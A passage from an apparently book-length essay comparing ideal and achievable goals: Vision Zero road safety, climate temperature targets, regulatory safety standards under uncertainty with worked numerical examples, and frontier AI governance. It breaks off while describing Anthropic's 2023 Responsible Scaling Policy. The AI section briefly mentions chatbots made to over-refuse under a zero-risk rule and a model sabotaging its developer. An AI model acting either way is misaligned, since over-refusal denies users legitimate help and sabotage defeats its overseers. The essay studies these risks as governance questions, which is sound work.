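The road safety researcher Rune Elvik found that Norwegian counties with numerical targets in the 1980s reduced their accident rates more than counties with targets expressed only in words, and that counties with highly ambitious numerical targets did best. S. C. Wong and colleagues later compared road deaths before and after 14 countries set numerical targets between 1981 and 1999, and found a significant overall reduction. A 2011 update changed some of the estimates but not the main conclusion.

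These results support setting numerical targets, but they are weaker evidence that the targets caused the improvement, because the counties and countries chose their own. A county that already planned to spend more on safety would be more likely to announce an ambitious target. A government may also set a target after an unusually bad year, when deaths would probably have fallen anyway. Neither study compared a target of zero with a demanding target above zero. Sweden had had numerical targets since 1982, so in 1997 it changed the kind of target it used.

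A target of zero may remove one reason for agencies to hold back. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood found that managers in England's health service tended not to exceed their targets even when they could, because they would then be given harder ones. An agency whose final goal is zero already knows that officials will ask for more. Interim targets could still lead it to hold back, but this problem should be milder in Sweden, which does not reward or punish its road agencies based on whether they meet these targets.

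### Criteria for a rational goal

Many critics call Vision Zero irrational because nobody can reach it. Rosencrantz assesses this complaint with four criteria that Karin Edvardsson and Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2005. They start from the idea that people set a goal in order to achieve something, so a rational goal is one that helps them to achieve it. It should be:

- Precise. People should know which direction to go in, how far and by when. Vision Zero meets the first two conditions but has no deadline. A government that misses an interim target can therefore set an easier one without contradicting the goal.
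- Evaluable. People should be able to measure their progress. Officials can count deaths and serious injuries, but the goal gives them no way to compare the two. In the first years after 1997, deaths fell while serious injuries did not.
- Approachable. People should be able to get closer to the goal, even if they can never reach it. Rosencrantz considers this the least of Vision Zero's problems.
- Motivating. People should want to act on it. Rosencrantz warns that a goal far beyond present performance may discourage them, and leaves open whether this one does.

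The criteria can conflict. A deadline would make Vision Zero more precise, but it might make the goal less believable and so less motivating. Rosencrantz concludes that Vision Zero meets all four criteria at least minimally and is therefore rational. Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson (2007), in *Vision Zero*, conclude more cautiously that the goal is "not irrational".

The cautious wording seems right, since Rosencrantz had no evidence about motivation. But the test is fairly easy to pass, since a target of 270 deaths by 2007 would also pass and would be more precise. The criteria help rebut the objection that an unreachable goal cannot guide anyone, but they do not help a government choose between two goals that can both guide people.

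### Objections to Vision Zero and the replies

Elvik argued in 1999 that eliminating one cause of death could raise the total number of deaths, because very expensive road measures would leave the country poorer and poorer people die younger. Defenders of zero-death targets reply that nobody can convert lost income into deaths so precisely. Spending on safety is also income for somebody, and life expectancy also depends on other things, such as income equality. This is an answer to Elvik's calculation, but not to the simpler objection that the money could save more lives elsewhere. Elvik claimed in 2003 that Sweden and Norway would have improved road safety more by choosing measures according to their costs and benefits.

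Others object that safety should not take priority over everything else. Defenders reply that Vision Zero does not give it that priority, since Sweden would otherwise have had to stop all traffic in 1997. They distinguish two ways of making compromises. Economic ministries usually compromise first and then set the goal, so they aim for a level of unemployment that fits their other plans. Police forces set the goal first and compromise afterwards. They aim to prevent all killings, though they never have enough officers to do so. Vision Zero takes the second approach to road safety. Both approaches could lead to the same budget this year, but under the second, the deaths that remain count as a failure, so someone has to keep looking for ways to prevent them.

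The Norwegian researcher Beate Elvebakk compares driving to skiing or swimming, where society accepts some deaths because people choose the risk. The comparison is poor for a pedestrian hit by a speeding car, and most people who die on the roads had little choice but to travel on them. Elvebakk also regards devices such as alcohol interlocks, which stop a drunk driver from starting the car, as paternalistic. Defenders answer that interlocks protect other people. Speed limits do too, but seat belt reminders and the Swedish campaign to get 80 per cent of cyclists into helmets mainly protect the people who wear the belts and helmets.

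The same goal can also lead to very different policing. In New York, which adopted Vision Zero in 2014, the police confiscated 923 electric bicycles in 2017 and issued nearly 1,800 criminal summonses, mostly to immigrant delivery workers. The researcher Do Lee says there was no good evidence that these riders were causing serious injuries. Defenders of Vision Zero accept the criticism but blame the city's methods, not the goal. But a goal that specifies only the result doesn't rule out such methods. Even in Sweden, the consensus behind Vision Zero weakened once officials tried to write specific duties for road and vehicle designers into law.

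Another objection is that a low accident count does not prove that an organisation is safe. The psychologist James Reason warned that an organisation can go for years without an accident through luck alone. This matters less on roads, where hundreds of deaths a year give a fairly steady count, than in a nuclear plant, where a single accident could outweigh decades of good figures.

In the preface to *The Vision Zero Handbook*, Edvardsson Björnberg, Hansson and colleagues (2023) are more confident about the record than the comparisons justify. They say that experience has shown "again and again" that the approach can reduce deaths efficiently. They add that setting the goal is not enough, and that the approach works when people apply it systematically and treat each serious accident as a failure that must not happen again. Barriers, cameras and better cars clearly saved lives in Sweden, but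 it is much harder to say whether a government with an ordinary target would have built as many barriers.

### How governments adopted 2°C and 1.5°C

According to SWP (2013), a German foreign policy institute, the European Union began campaigning in the mid-1990s for a 2°C limit on global warming, and the UN climate conference in Cancún formally adopted it in 2010. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to hold warming "well below" 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C, the limit small island states had demanded.

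The 1.5°C and 2°C climate targets are ideal in a somewhat different sense from zero deaths. Warming of 1.5°C would still harm people, and some economists thought even the 2°C target was too strict to be worth the cost. Governments presented both as limits the world could stay within.

The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* estimated that greenhouse gas emissions in 2024 were equivalent to 57.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, 2.3 per cent more than in 2023. It projected warming of about 2.8°C this century under current policies, and of 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries kept all their pledges. The World Meteorological Organization estimated that 2024 was about 1.55°C warmer than pre-industrial times, and 2025 about 1.4°C warmer. The Paris goal refers to the average over a couple of decades, so a single year above 1.5°C does not breach it, but the UN Environment Programme expects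 that average to pass 1.5°C within about ten years.

### Carbon removal in the models

For years, governments could point to computer scenarios in which the world met its climate targets. *Climate policy decision making in contexts of deep uncertainty* (Workman, Darch and colleagues, 2021) examines how those scenarios meet them. The scenarios come from integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy, land use and the climate. Modellers typically set a temperature limit and have the computer find the cheapest way to stay within it, often assuming that everyone knows what future technologies will cost. Nearly all the scenarios that stay below 2°C rely on removing huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air, mostly later in the century. The usual methods are planting forests, and growing crops to burn for energy and storing the resulting carbon dioxide underground.

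Suppose, to use invented figures, that the world can emit only another 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and that cutting emissions fast enough to stay within that limit would be very expensive. If modellers assume that removing carbon dioxide will be fairly cheap after 2050, their cheapest scenario may be to emit 800 billion tonnes and remove 300 billion later. In that scenario, net emissions are back within the limit by the end of the century. If the removal never happens, the world will have emitted 300 billion tonnes too much, with no way to reverse it.

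*Can we really limit global warming to "well below" two degrees centigrade?* (2017), from the Norwegian climate research centre CICERO, called the goal feasible "only in a theoretical sense, in a model". In *Climate Targets and Moral Corruption*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner objects that analysts count the world as "on track" if it has a 50 to 66 per cent chance of meeting the target, and that these odds already assume carbon removal will work. He compares this to a school calling a child on track to graduate when the odds are little better than a coin toss. In his view, the present generation is taking a gamble whose losses would fall mostly on later ones.

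Workman and colleagues object that people have treated one set of assumptions as the best plan. They would still use models and carbon removal. Aviation, steel, cement and farming will probably still produce some emissions in 2050, and something will have to offset them. But they would rather use robust decision making, and include futures in which removal fails or stays small. They describe how to do this but do not carry it out, so nobody knows yet whether it would lead to better climate policy.

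Baard worried that governments would lower their targets to match their present abilities. With the 1.5°C target, the limit stayed fixed and estimates of what people could do rose to match it. Climate negotiators wanted 1.5°C to be both the right limit and an achievable one, which gave everyone a reason to accept optimistic assumptions. Vision Zero avoided this problem because its supporters never had to produce a scenario in which Sweden reached zero by a certain date.

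### Keeping a target that will probably be missed

Baard asks whether limiting warming to 2°C can remain a sensible goal as the chance of meeting it shrinks. Even if nobody has a duty to do the impossible, a government that says it cannot cut emissions faster may only mean that it would lose an election, which Estlund would not count as an inability. If a goal would prevent great harm, people should therefore hold claims that it is out of reach to a fairly high standard before giving it up.

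A missed temperature limit can still guide policy, because 1.6°C of warming does less harm than 1.8°C. The limit meets Rosencrantz's condition of being approachable, at least until the world passes it. After that, people can get closer to 1.5°C only by removing carbon or waiting a very long time, although they can still avoid further warming. The limit also gives people a standard for measuring pledges. Projected warming is 2.8°C under current policies and 2.3 to 2.5°C under the pledges. Barrett and Dannenberg's students similarly contributed less than they had promised.

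Keeping the target has drawbacks, though. Leaders who keep saying that 1.5°C is within reach will lose credibility when it visibly isn't. A commentary in *Nature Geoscience*, *Define limits for temperature overshoot targets*, warns that the stricter goal could even weaken policy. If most routes to 1.5°C involve passing it and coming back down, governments may come to think they can exceed any limit for a while. The commentary recommends strict limits on how warming may develop on the way to the goal. Project Syndicate's *Beyond the Two-Degree Target* argues that leaders should change their whole approach rather than keep 2°C or replace it with a softer number. If governments did relax the limit once, people would expect them to do it again.

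When governments signed the Paris Agreement, the UN Environment Programme was projecting 3 to 3.5°C of warming, so the outlook has improved. But solar panels and batteries also became far cheaper in those years, partly because some governments subsidized them for their own industrial reasons. The target may have encouraged some of that spending. The agreement has no penalties for missing a pledge, so enforcement can explain very little of the improvement. And because almost every country signed, there is no group of similar countries without the target to compare the signatories with.

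### Differences between roads and climate

Road deaths and emissions differ in ways unrelated to the targets, so Sweden doing well with zero and the world doing badly with 1.5°C doesn't show that an ideal works better than a supposedly achievable limit. The Swedish state runs the main roads and can put up a barrier without asking anyone abroad, and the people it saves are mostly its own citizens. With emissions, each country is tempted to free ride, as Barrett and Dannenberg's students were, and would be tempted under either kind of target.

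Missing a climate target also has different consequences from missing a road-death target. The count of road deaths starts again at zero every January, so a bad year does not make the next one worse. Sweden could miss its target for 2007 and try again with better roads and cars. Because carbon dioxide accumulates, a government that misses an emissions target has to make larger cuts afterwards to stay within the same limit, and the longer it waits, the more it has to rely on carbon removal.

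## Choosing a safety standard when the risk cannot be measured

A safety standard is a rule that sets the level of risk an activity may carry or the precautions it must include. Failing to meet one has more immediate effects than missing a policy target. When Sweden missed its 2007 target for road deaths, people could keep driving, but the owner of a ferry with too few lifeboats must add some or keep it in port.

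Feasibility matters more for a standard than for a target. A country can aim for zero road deaths for decades without reaching it, and may save lives by getting closer. But a law banning any road where someone might die would close every road immediately. People also need to know whether they comply with a standard now, so officials have to set a numerical limit or list precautions while experts still disagree about the danger.

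American "zero tolerance" policies turned an ideal into a binding rule. In 1990, customs officers seized two research ships over small amounts of marijuana on board, and the US Customs Service quietly dropped its policy soon after. Many schools adopted similar rules, and an eleven-year-old boy died because his school's drug rules prevented him from bringing his inhaler.

Regulators mostly choose among five kinds of standard, or combine them:

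| Standard | Role of feasibility | What regulators must know |
|---|---|---|
| Zero risk | None | Whether the activity can do harm |
| Numerical limit | Often affects where officials set the limit, but not whether people must obey it | The size of the risk or exposure |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Excuses precautions that cost far too much | The size of the risk and the cost of each precaution |
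| Best available technology | Determines how strict the rule is | What equipment exists and how well it works |
| Safety margin | Limits how large a margin people can afford | Roughly what load or dose does harm |

### Zero risk

The Delaney clause in American food law prohibits additives that cause cancer in people or animals. Congress passed one version for food additives in 1958 and another for colourings in 1960. The clause applies even if the risk to people is low or absent, as DLA Piper's *FDA bans Red Dye No. 3 under the Delaney Clause* (2025) explains.

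In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration used it to ban Red No. 3, a cherry-red dye used in sweets and cakes. Male rats had developed cancer after high doses, through a hormonal process that does not occur in humans. FDA (2025) said that the available science did not support claims that the dye put people at risk, but that it had to act "as a matter of law". The rule was absolute, but it still depended on enforcement. The agency had barred the dye from cosmetics nearly 35 years earlier, according to Fortune (2025), and acted on food only after campaigners filed a petition in 2022.

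Officials can apply the clause even when the size of the risk is deeply uncertain, but they still need evidence that the additive causes cancer, and studies miss many dangers. As a rough guide, studies of human populations can reliably detect an added risk only if it is at least a tenth of the risk people already face. If a chemical raised the share of people who die of heart attacks from 10 to 11 per cent, it would kill one in every hundred people exposed to it, and even a large study could easily miss the difference.

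A rule that bans only proven hazards will allow many undetected ones. Legislators could instead require companies to prove that a substance is completely harmless, but nobody can prove this, so the rule would permit nothing if officials applied it literally.

Banning a well-studied hazard may also push companies towards a less familiar one. Electronics manufacturers gave up the solvent trichloroethylene because of its environmental effects and replaced it with a similar chemical. Concerns about the ozone layer then led them to switch to Freon, which they later had to phase out too.

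### Numerical limits

In 2001, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, proposed dividing risks into three bands. If an activity gives someone more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each year, the operator must reduce the risk whatever the cost. HSE regards a risk below 1 in 1 million as broadly acceptable. Operators must reduce risks between these two levels as far as is reasonably practicable.

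The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that a risk is not acceptable merely because it is small. If someone hides a bomb that has a one in a billion chance of killing a stranger, the risk is far below any usual limit, but the stranger gets nothing in return. Small risks also add up. A thousand chemicals that each carry a one in a million chance of death together carry a risk of about one in a thousand.

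A limit also requires an estimate of the risk, and a good safety record can be misleading. About six million passengers crossed the Atlantic in the ten years to June 1911, and six died, or one in a million. The *Titanic* sank less than a year later. It had lifeboats for only about half the people on board, which was slightly more than the law required. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* warns that accident records covering too short a period may leave out the kinds of accident that matter, while longer ones may include accidents that happened under different conditions.

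The Open University notes that a "one in a million" estimate is usually an upper bound, so the real risk is probably lower and could be zero. Comparing an upper bound with the limit is cautious if the bound is correct. But under deep uncertainty, experts may not agree on the bound either, so two competent advisers could put the same factory in different bands.

Feasibility often affects where officials set a limit. In 1987, the American workplace regulator set the exposure limit for benzene, which causes cancer, at one part per million because it thought a lower limit would cost the petrochemical, coke and coal industries too much. Only 2.2 per cent of the workers exposed to benzene worked in those industries. The other 230,000 or so got weaker protection than their employers could have afforded. A lower general limit, with temporary exceptions for the three industries, would have avoided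 this.

### As low as reasonably practicable

During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project asked the radiologist Robert Stone to set tolerable radiation doses for its workers. He reported that no dose was known to be safe, and proposed keeping exposure as low as practically possible instead. Regulators now call this principle ALARA, for "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable".

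HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes a test that British law takes from a 1949 case about a coal mine. An operator may leave out a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it requires are grossly disproportionate to the risk. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject a precaution that costs £2 million and prevents harm worth £1 million, but the law may still require it. HSE says the courts have given little guidance on how far costs must exceed benefits before an operator can leave out a precaution.

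The standard becomes stricter as precautions become cheaper, without any change in the law. The radiation experts Bo Lindell and Dan Beninson argued in 1981 that even a very low dose is worth reducing if the cost is low enough. HSE departs from that idea in its lowest band, where operators don't have to look for cheap ways to reduce very small risks.

ALARP depends on probabilities. In *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty’s Inspector of Factories* (1990), Lord Jauncey said that the likelihood of harm has to be weighed against the cost of preventing it. Suppose a £5 million valve would prevent an accident that would do £1 billion of harm. An adviser who puts the chance of the accident at 1 in 100 expects the valve to prevent £10 million of harm and would require it. Another adviser, who puts the chance at 1 in 100,000, expects a benefit of £10,000 and would call the cost grossly disproportionate.

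HSE takes a more precautionary approach when there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur but the evidence is too uncertain for an ordinary assessment. Officials then describe credible ways the harm could happen, from the most likely bad case to the worst possible one, and regulate on that basis. For example, they may assume that a suspected carcinogen does cause cancer. This avoids having to agree on a probability, but people can still disagree about which cases are credible. The approach also can't cover dangers nobody has thought of, which HSE calls ignorance rather than uncertainty. HSE responds to ignorance by consulting widely and seeking other views on its thinking early.

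### Best available technology and safety margins

An 1874 British law required alkali works to use the "best practicable means" of preventing the release of harmful gases. Many modern environmental laws similarly require companies to use the best available technology. Regulators can apply such a rule without knowing how dangerous an emission is, which helps when scientists disagree about the danger.

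A rule that requires the best available technology may be far too lax or far too strict. The best filter on the market may still let through enough poison to kill a river's fish, or it may remove something harmless at great expense. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that such rules distract people from deciding how much protection they need. Some regulators also count equipment as "available" only if companies can afford it, so manufacturers sell equipment that is better than the "best available".

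Engineers use safety margins to allow for mistakes in their own calculations. They estimate the greatest load a structure will have to bear, then build it several times stronger than that load requires, in case the load is higher, the materials are weaker or the theory is wrong. Toxicologists often take the highest dose that had no observed effect on animals and divide it by 100. They allow a factor of 10 for differences between animals and people, and another 10 for differences among people.

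A safety margin is useful when nobody can give probabilities for the possible mistakes, but somebody still has to choose its size. An 1822 book on steam engines reported that one maker recommended testing boilers at two or three times their working pressure, while another recommended fifty times. Within a few years, most engineers had settled on three times. In 1873, after an explosion in Pennsylvania killed 13 people, the engineer Barnet Le Van argued that the usual margin was far too low. Boilers burst often enough for engineers to learn from the failures. Under deep uncertainty, engineers may have no such experience, and their first estimate may be wrong by much more than the margin allows.

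### A system with an unknown breaking point

The numbers in this example are invented. A system fails if its load exceeds a breaking point somewhere between 60 and 100. The regulator permits loads up to s, and people who use the system to that limit gain a benefit of s. A failure causes a loss of L.

If every breaking point between 60 and 100 is equally likely, the expected result of permitting a load in that range is

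E(s) = s − L × (s − 60)/40

Each extra unit of load adds 1 to the benefit and L/40 to the expected cost. If L is more than 40, the regulator should permit only 60. If L is less than 40, it should permit 100 and accept the failure. Nothing in between is better than both, as these expected results show:

| Permitted load | L = 20 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 80 | 70 | 30 |
| 100 | 80 | 0 |

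Maximin, which picks the option with the best worst case, gives the same dividing line. A load of 60 always gives 60. The worst result from any higher load s is s − L, which is greatest when s is 100. Since 100 − L is more than 60 only if L is less than 40, the regulator would again permit a load of 100 when L is below 40 and 60 when L is above it.

The two rules can lead to different choices if the breaking points are not equally likely. Suppose another adviser gives a 90 per cent chance that the system can bear 100 and a 10 per cent chance that it fails just above 60. She would permit 100 as long as L was less than 400. If L is 100, she expects a result of 90 from permitting 100, but the maximin choice is still 60. Her colleagues could ask her to accept 60 because they cannot agree on the odds, but by her own estimate this would lower the expected result by 30.

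A zero-risk standard would permit 60 in this example, because everyone agrees that the system can bear it. A safety margin might be stricter or less strict. Dividing the middle estimate of 80 by 2 gives a limit of 40, which is safe but gives up 20 units of benefit. Dividing it by 1.25 gives 64, with a 10 per cent chance of failure if all breaking points are equally likely.

Suppose that nobody knows the lower bound, so the breaking point could be anywhere from 0 to 100. The limit of 40 is no longer certain to be safe. A zero-risk standard permits nothing, because even the smallest load might cause a failure. Maximin also permits nothing if L is more than 100. If tests showed that the system could bear 20, even a regulator who insisted on zero risk could permit 20. Evidence about the upper bound would not let that regulator permit any more.

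### Starting strict and learning

So far, the regulator has had to choose one permanent limit. Suppose instead that people will use the system for ten years, the breaking point is again between 60 and 100, and L is 30. A regulator who looked only one year ahead would permit 100, since 100 − 30 is more than 60. But the best choice over ten years depends on whether people can repair the system and whether the regulator can learn. The table assumes that tests are free and that a failure reveals the breaking point.

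| Limit | Average total if people can repair the system each time | Average total if the first failure is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 every year | 700 | 70 |
| 60 every year | 600 | 600 |
| 60 for one year of tests, then the known breaking point | 780 | 780 |
| 100 for one year, then the known breaking point | 790 | 70 |

If people can repair the system, the regulator can learn from a failure, and starting at 100 is slightly better than starting at 60. If the failure is permanent, starting at 100 loses nearly all the benefit. A regulator who doesn't know whether people could repair the system therefore risks a much smaller loss by starting at 60, the stricter standard.

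Starting with a strict limit and relaxing it later works only if the regulator can learn during the strict period. A year of use under a low limit does not show whether the system can bear a higher one. The inventor Richard Trevithick wrote in 1812 that he tested his boilers by forcing in water at four times the pressure of the steam. A boiler that bursts under cold water does much less damage than one that bursts under steam, so he could find weak boilers fairly safely. Some hazards have no such test, such as an organism that can spread in the wild, where a small release may be as irreversible as a large one.

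Strict rules can also prevent learning about the risk. In 2000, the European Commission advised governments to keep precautionary measures as long as the evidence was incomplete and the risk still seemed too high. But if a ban stops research as well as use, the evidence may stay incomplete and the ban may last indefinitely. A regulator could avoid this by exempting carefully controlled tests and setting a date to review the results.

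### What strictness costs

If the breaking point is really 100, a limit of 60 means users lose 40 units of benefit every year. Such losses are hard to see because they include projects that were never built, such as power stations that were too expensive. In 2025, a British government taskforce argued that overly complex regulation had contributed to a "relative decline" in the country's ability to build nuclear projects quickly and cheaply (UK government, *Taskforce calls for radical reset of nuclear regulation in UK*).

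People may also evade a strict rule. Eighteenth-century steam engines had safety valves that released the pressure before it became dangerous. Operators often tied the valves down to get more power, which led to serious accidents. Engine makers then added a second valve that the operators could not reach, sometimes in a locked box. Companies can also evade a rule by defining its terms loosely. Some count a factory as having "zero discharge" if it turns its wastewater into solid waste and buries it, even if the landfill leaks.

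Activities may also move to places with weaker rules. Some other countries still allow certain uses of Red No. 3, but the FDA says imported food must meet American requirements, so a candy maker cannot avoid the US ban by moving its factory abroad. Applying product rules to imports is less effective when the danger comes from the manufacturing process. A chemical company could move a dangerous process to another country and sell the same product at home. If its pollution crossed the border, the stricter country could lose the factory and still suffer some of the harm.

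### A minimum that rises over time

Many safety systems combine a binding minimum with a more ambitious long-term aim. Radiation workers, for instance, have fixed dose limits, but their employers must also reduce doses further where this is reasonably achievable, a requirement known as ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"). Hansson calls ALARA, best available technology and Vision Zero "improvement principles", because under each of them no risk above zero is fully satisfactory.

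As with Vision Zero, the long-term aim gives people a reason to keep looking for affordable ways to make improvements that are currently too expensive. For example, gates at hundreds of remote railway crossings might cost so much that they fail a cost-benefit analysis, but a railway company aiming for zero deaths would keep looking for a cheaper gate.

A government can also announce in advance when the minimum will rise. California's Zero Emission Vehicle Mandate of 1990 required carmakers to move in steps towards selling cars with no exhaust emissions. A road ministry might require central barriers on new roads with speed limits above 100 kilometres an hour from 2030, and on those with limits above 80 from 2035. Builders would have time to prepare, and the government would not have to enforce a rule before anyone could meet it.

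Such a schedule still relies on a forecast of what will be feasible. If barriers stay too expensive, the government will have to either delay the 2035 rule, which is unfair to builders who have already invested, or stop some useful roads from being built. If barriers become cheap sooner than expected, people will die on roads that could have had barriers. A review every few years would reduce both problems, but builders would be less sure what to prepare for.

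Standards that only become stricter cause a different problem. Modern equipment can find cracks in old nuclear plants that nobody could have detected when the plants opened. In a 2002 report, the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency asked whether a regulator should require the repair of a crack that is not growing if the repair might weaken other safety features.

*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, 2025) recommends that the British government, not individual regulators, decide how much risk is tolerable. The taskforce complained of "a one-way ratchet" of excessive regulation, a phrase the Nuclear Industry Association quotes with approval. The law firm Burges Salmon wants to require only proportionate precautions, instead of every precaution whose cost is not grossly disproportionate, and says the taskforce adopted essentially the test it had proposed. In a statement to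 Parliament as energy minister, also titled *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, Shanks (2026) accepted that the system was "fragmented, slow, and overly cautious" and promised to maintain high safety standards. The government expects to finish its reforms by the end of 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International, so nobody yet knows how they will affect safety or costs.

Whether a safety standard should become stricter or looser over time depends on what regulators still need to learn. Governments already know the harm from road deaths well but need cheaper ways to prevent them, so they can start with an affordable minimum standard and raise it. When a system could fail permanently at an unknown point, regulators still need to learn how much it can bear. If they start with a lax limit and plan to tighten it later, the system might fail before they do.

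## Ideal and achievable safety standards for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Setting a safety standard for these systems is hard because nobody knows how capable a model can become before it causes a disaster, and some possible disasters would be permanent. The companies also compete, so one that adopts a strict standard may fall behind another that does not.

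Forecasts of AI progress show how deep the uncertainty is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, reviewed predictions of when AI will match people at most economically valuable work. In early 2026, prediction markets pointed to the 2030s, a large survey of experts pointed to 2047, and some leaders of AI companies expected it within one to four years. Part of the gap comes from different definitions, but people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions about timing and risk.

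### Usefulness and feasibility

An AI company could accept one of two safety standards. Under the first, an outside organisation audits the company every quarter and forbids large training runs, the computations that produce a new model, unless there is strong evidence that they are safe. Under the second, the company audits itself as it sees fit and reports whatever its auditors consider dangerous. Outside audits would probably prevent more harm, but the company is more likely to accept internal ones. Some writers on AI governance call this the usefulness-feasibility trade-off. A standard's usefulness is how much it would reduce the risk of catastrophe if companies followed it, and its feasibility is the chance that they will adopt it.

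In a hypothetical case, outside audits would cut the risk by 40 per cent and have a 20 per cent chance of adoption, while internal audits would cut it by 10 per cent and have a 70 per cent chance. The expected reduction is 8 per cent for outside audits and 7 per cent for internal ones, so outside audits are the slightly better proposal. Internal audits would be better if outside audits had less than a 17.5 per cent chance of adoption. Two advisers who put that chance at 10 and 30 per cent would therefore disagree about which standard to propose.

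Campaigners can also propose one standard and then the other. If neither proposal affects the other's chances, the expected reduction is 13.6 per cent in either order. But companies that have agreed to internal audits may face less pressure to do more. If this halves the chance of getting outside audits later, starting with the easy standard gives an expected reduction of only 11.5 per cent. If starting with the demanding standard instead annoyed the companies so much that the chance of internal audits fell to 30 per cent, the expected reduction would be 10.4 per cent.

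The trade-off has exceptions. Good protection against hackers makes a catastrophe less likely and also protects a company's trade secrets, so companies have selfish reasons to accept it. A clear argument that a standard would prevent harm can also make the standard more feasible, because many people who run AI companies worry about catastrophes themselves. Some object that the trade-off matters less for laws, since legislators need not care whether companies find a rule easy to follow. Others reply that it takes another form, since laws bind every company, which makes them more useful, but are hard to pass and may get worse in the legislature.

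People who point out the trade-off also worry that too much effort goes into proposals that companies would readily accept. A company may adopt an easy standard mainly to look responsible, and if several groups offer competing standards, companies will tend to choose the least demanding. A serious accident could quickly increase willingness to accept a strict standard, and if nobody had worked out the details by then, governments might have to write the rules in a hurry.

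### The nirvana fallacy

The economist Harold Demsetz argued in 1969 that policymakers often compare a real arrangement with an ideal one, find that it falls short, and conclude that it is inefficient. He called this the "nirvana" approach and wanted people to compare arrangements they could actually have. Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, finds three mistakes that Demsetz described in proposals for regulating AI:

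- "The grass is always greener." Demsetz accused Kenneth Arrow of showing that private companies invest too little in research without showing that a government would do better. Zhang thinks people who want governments to license or audit AI often describe the companies' faults and forget that governments may lack expertise and react slowly.
- "Free lunch." People ignore what their remedy would cost. Zhang says that one article of China's 2023 rules for generative AI sets an unattainable zero-risk standard, which pushes companies to make chatbots that refuse too many requests.
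- "People could be different." People judge AI against a world in which everyone behaves perfectly. For example, some want language models to have a duty to tell the truth, though people often speak carelessly, or demand fuller explanations from AI than they would from a human official.

Zhang's case against ideal standards is mostly about cost. His advice to compare real options is sound, but it does not favour lenient standards over strict ones, because a fair comparison could support either. Zhang says he is not challenging the conclusion of any particular proposal. He also judges companies more generously than governments, expecting market forces to make AI companies reduce risks "automatically, voluntarily, and continuously". This looks like the first mistake on his own list.

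He adds that self-regulation sometimes works when users can see the improvement. They can see whether a chatbot gives rude answers, but most of them would never notice whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, and the victims might not be customers. Most of his examples are problems that people already live with and can try to correct, such as bias and misinformation, but they would have no chance to correct a permanent catastrophe.

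### Private governance with modest aims

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a system designed around what governments and companies can do now. Private bodies would check whether AI developers took enough care, and the government would authorise and oversee these bodies. Joining would be voluntary, but developers that joined would gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models. Several bodies would compete, so people could find out which methods of oversight worked best.

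Ball aims for "a modicum of order" in AI development because he does not think anyone can gain absolute control over it. He expects people to solve the technical problems piecemeal and never perfectly, much as Lindblom described officials muddling through. He also thinks nobody can predict what kind of governance people will need after the transition to advanced AI, partly because AI will change governments too, so he proposes a process for solving problems rather than a final goal.

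This argument depends largely on deep uncertainty, which has already caused trouble for more rigid rules. Ball notes that many early proposals covered only models above a technical threshold, such as a certain amount of computing power used in training. They would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from a later stage of training. He would instead regulate the companies that build frontier models and cover everything they develop.

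Developers might choose whichever private body was most lenient, and Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this. Anthropic proposed another remedy in June 2026, when Amodei, its chief executive, published an essay on AI policy. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, under the company's proposed law, independent evaluators would be rated and assigned to developers, who would also have to report serious security incidents within 15 days.

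If the system is voluntary, the companies with the weakest safeguards might have the least reason to join. The reward for joining is protection from lawsuits over misuse, which matters little to a developer that does not expect to be sued. That protection is also poorly suited to rewarding developers for preventing a model from sabotaging them, because such sabotage does not involve misuse by a customer.

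### Describing the ideal first

A standard that every competitor accepts may still be unsafe. For example, AI companies could all agree to protect their models with security measures that thieves could easily get past. People need some other way to judge whether a standard is good enough, and one approach is to start by describing what good governance would look like.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe identified "AI ideal governance" as a field of study in 2018. Researchers in this field ask what institutions and norms should govern AI in the future, including what a private laboratory fully committed to safety would write in its constitution. Such an ideal can allow for imperfect people. For example, choosing some officials by lot might make up for the faults of politicians.

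Critics raise much the same objections to these ideals as to other utopian goals. Defenders again answer that people can revise them, and add that some people find hope more motivating than fear. Because the path of AI is so uncertain, they suggest choosing goals that people could reach by several routes. They also say that an ideal can clarify policy even if nobody reaches it. For example, people who want AI to do only the dull work might develop systems that work alongside humans, while people who want it to do all the work may need a universal basic income.

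The example shows that an ideal can help people choose a direction. A safety standard depends less on such visions, because people who disagree about the future of work can still agree that nobody should use AI to start a pandemic. The most useful ideal may be a narrow benchmark that describes what every developer would have to do to keep the risk of catastrophe low. Like viatopia, it would leave most questions about the final goal open. Anthropic has published a benchmark of this kind alongside its own, less demanding plans.

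### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic (2023) described catastrophic risks as large-scale devastation directly caused by an AI model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the company had to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL).

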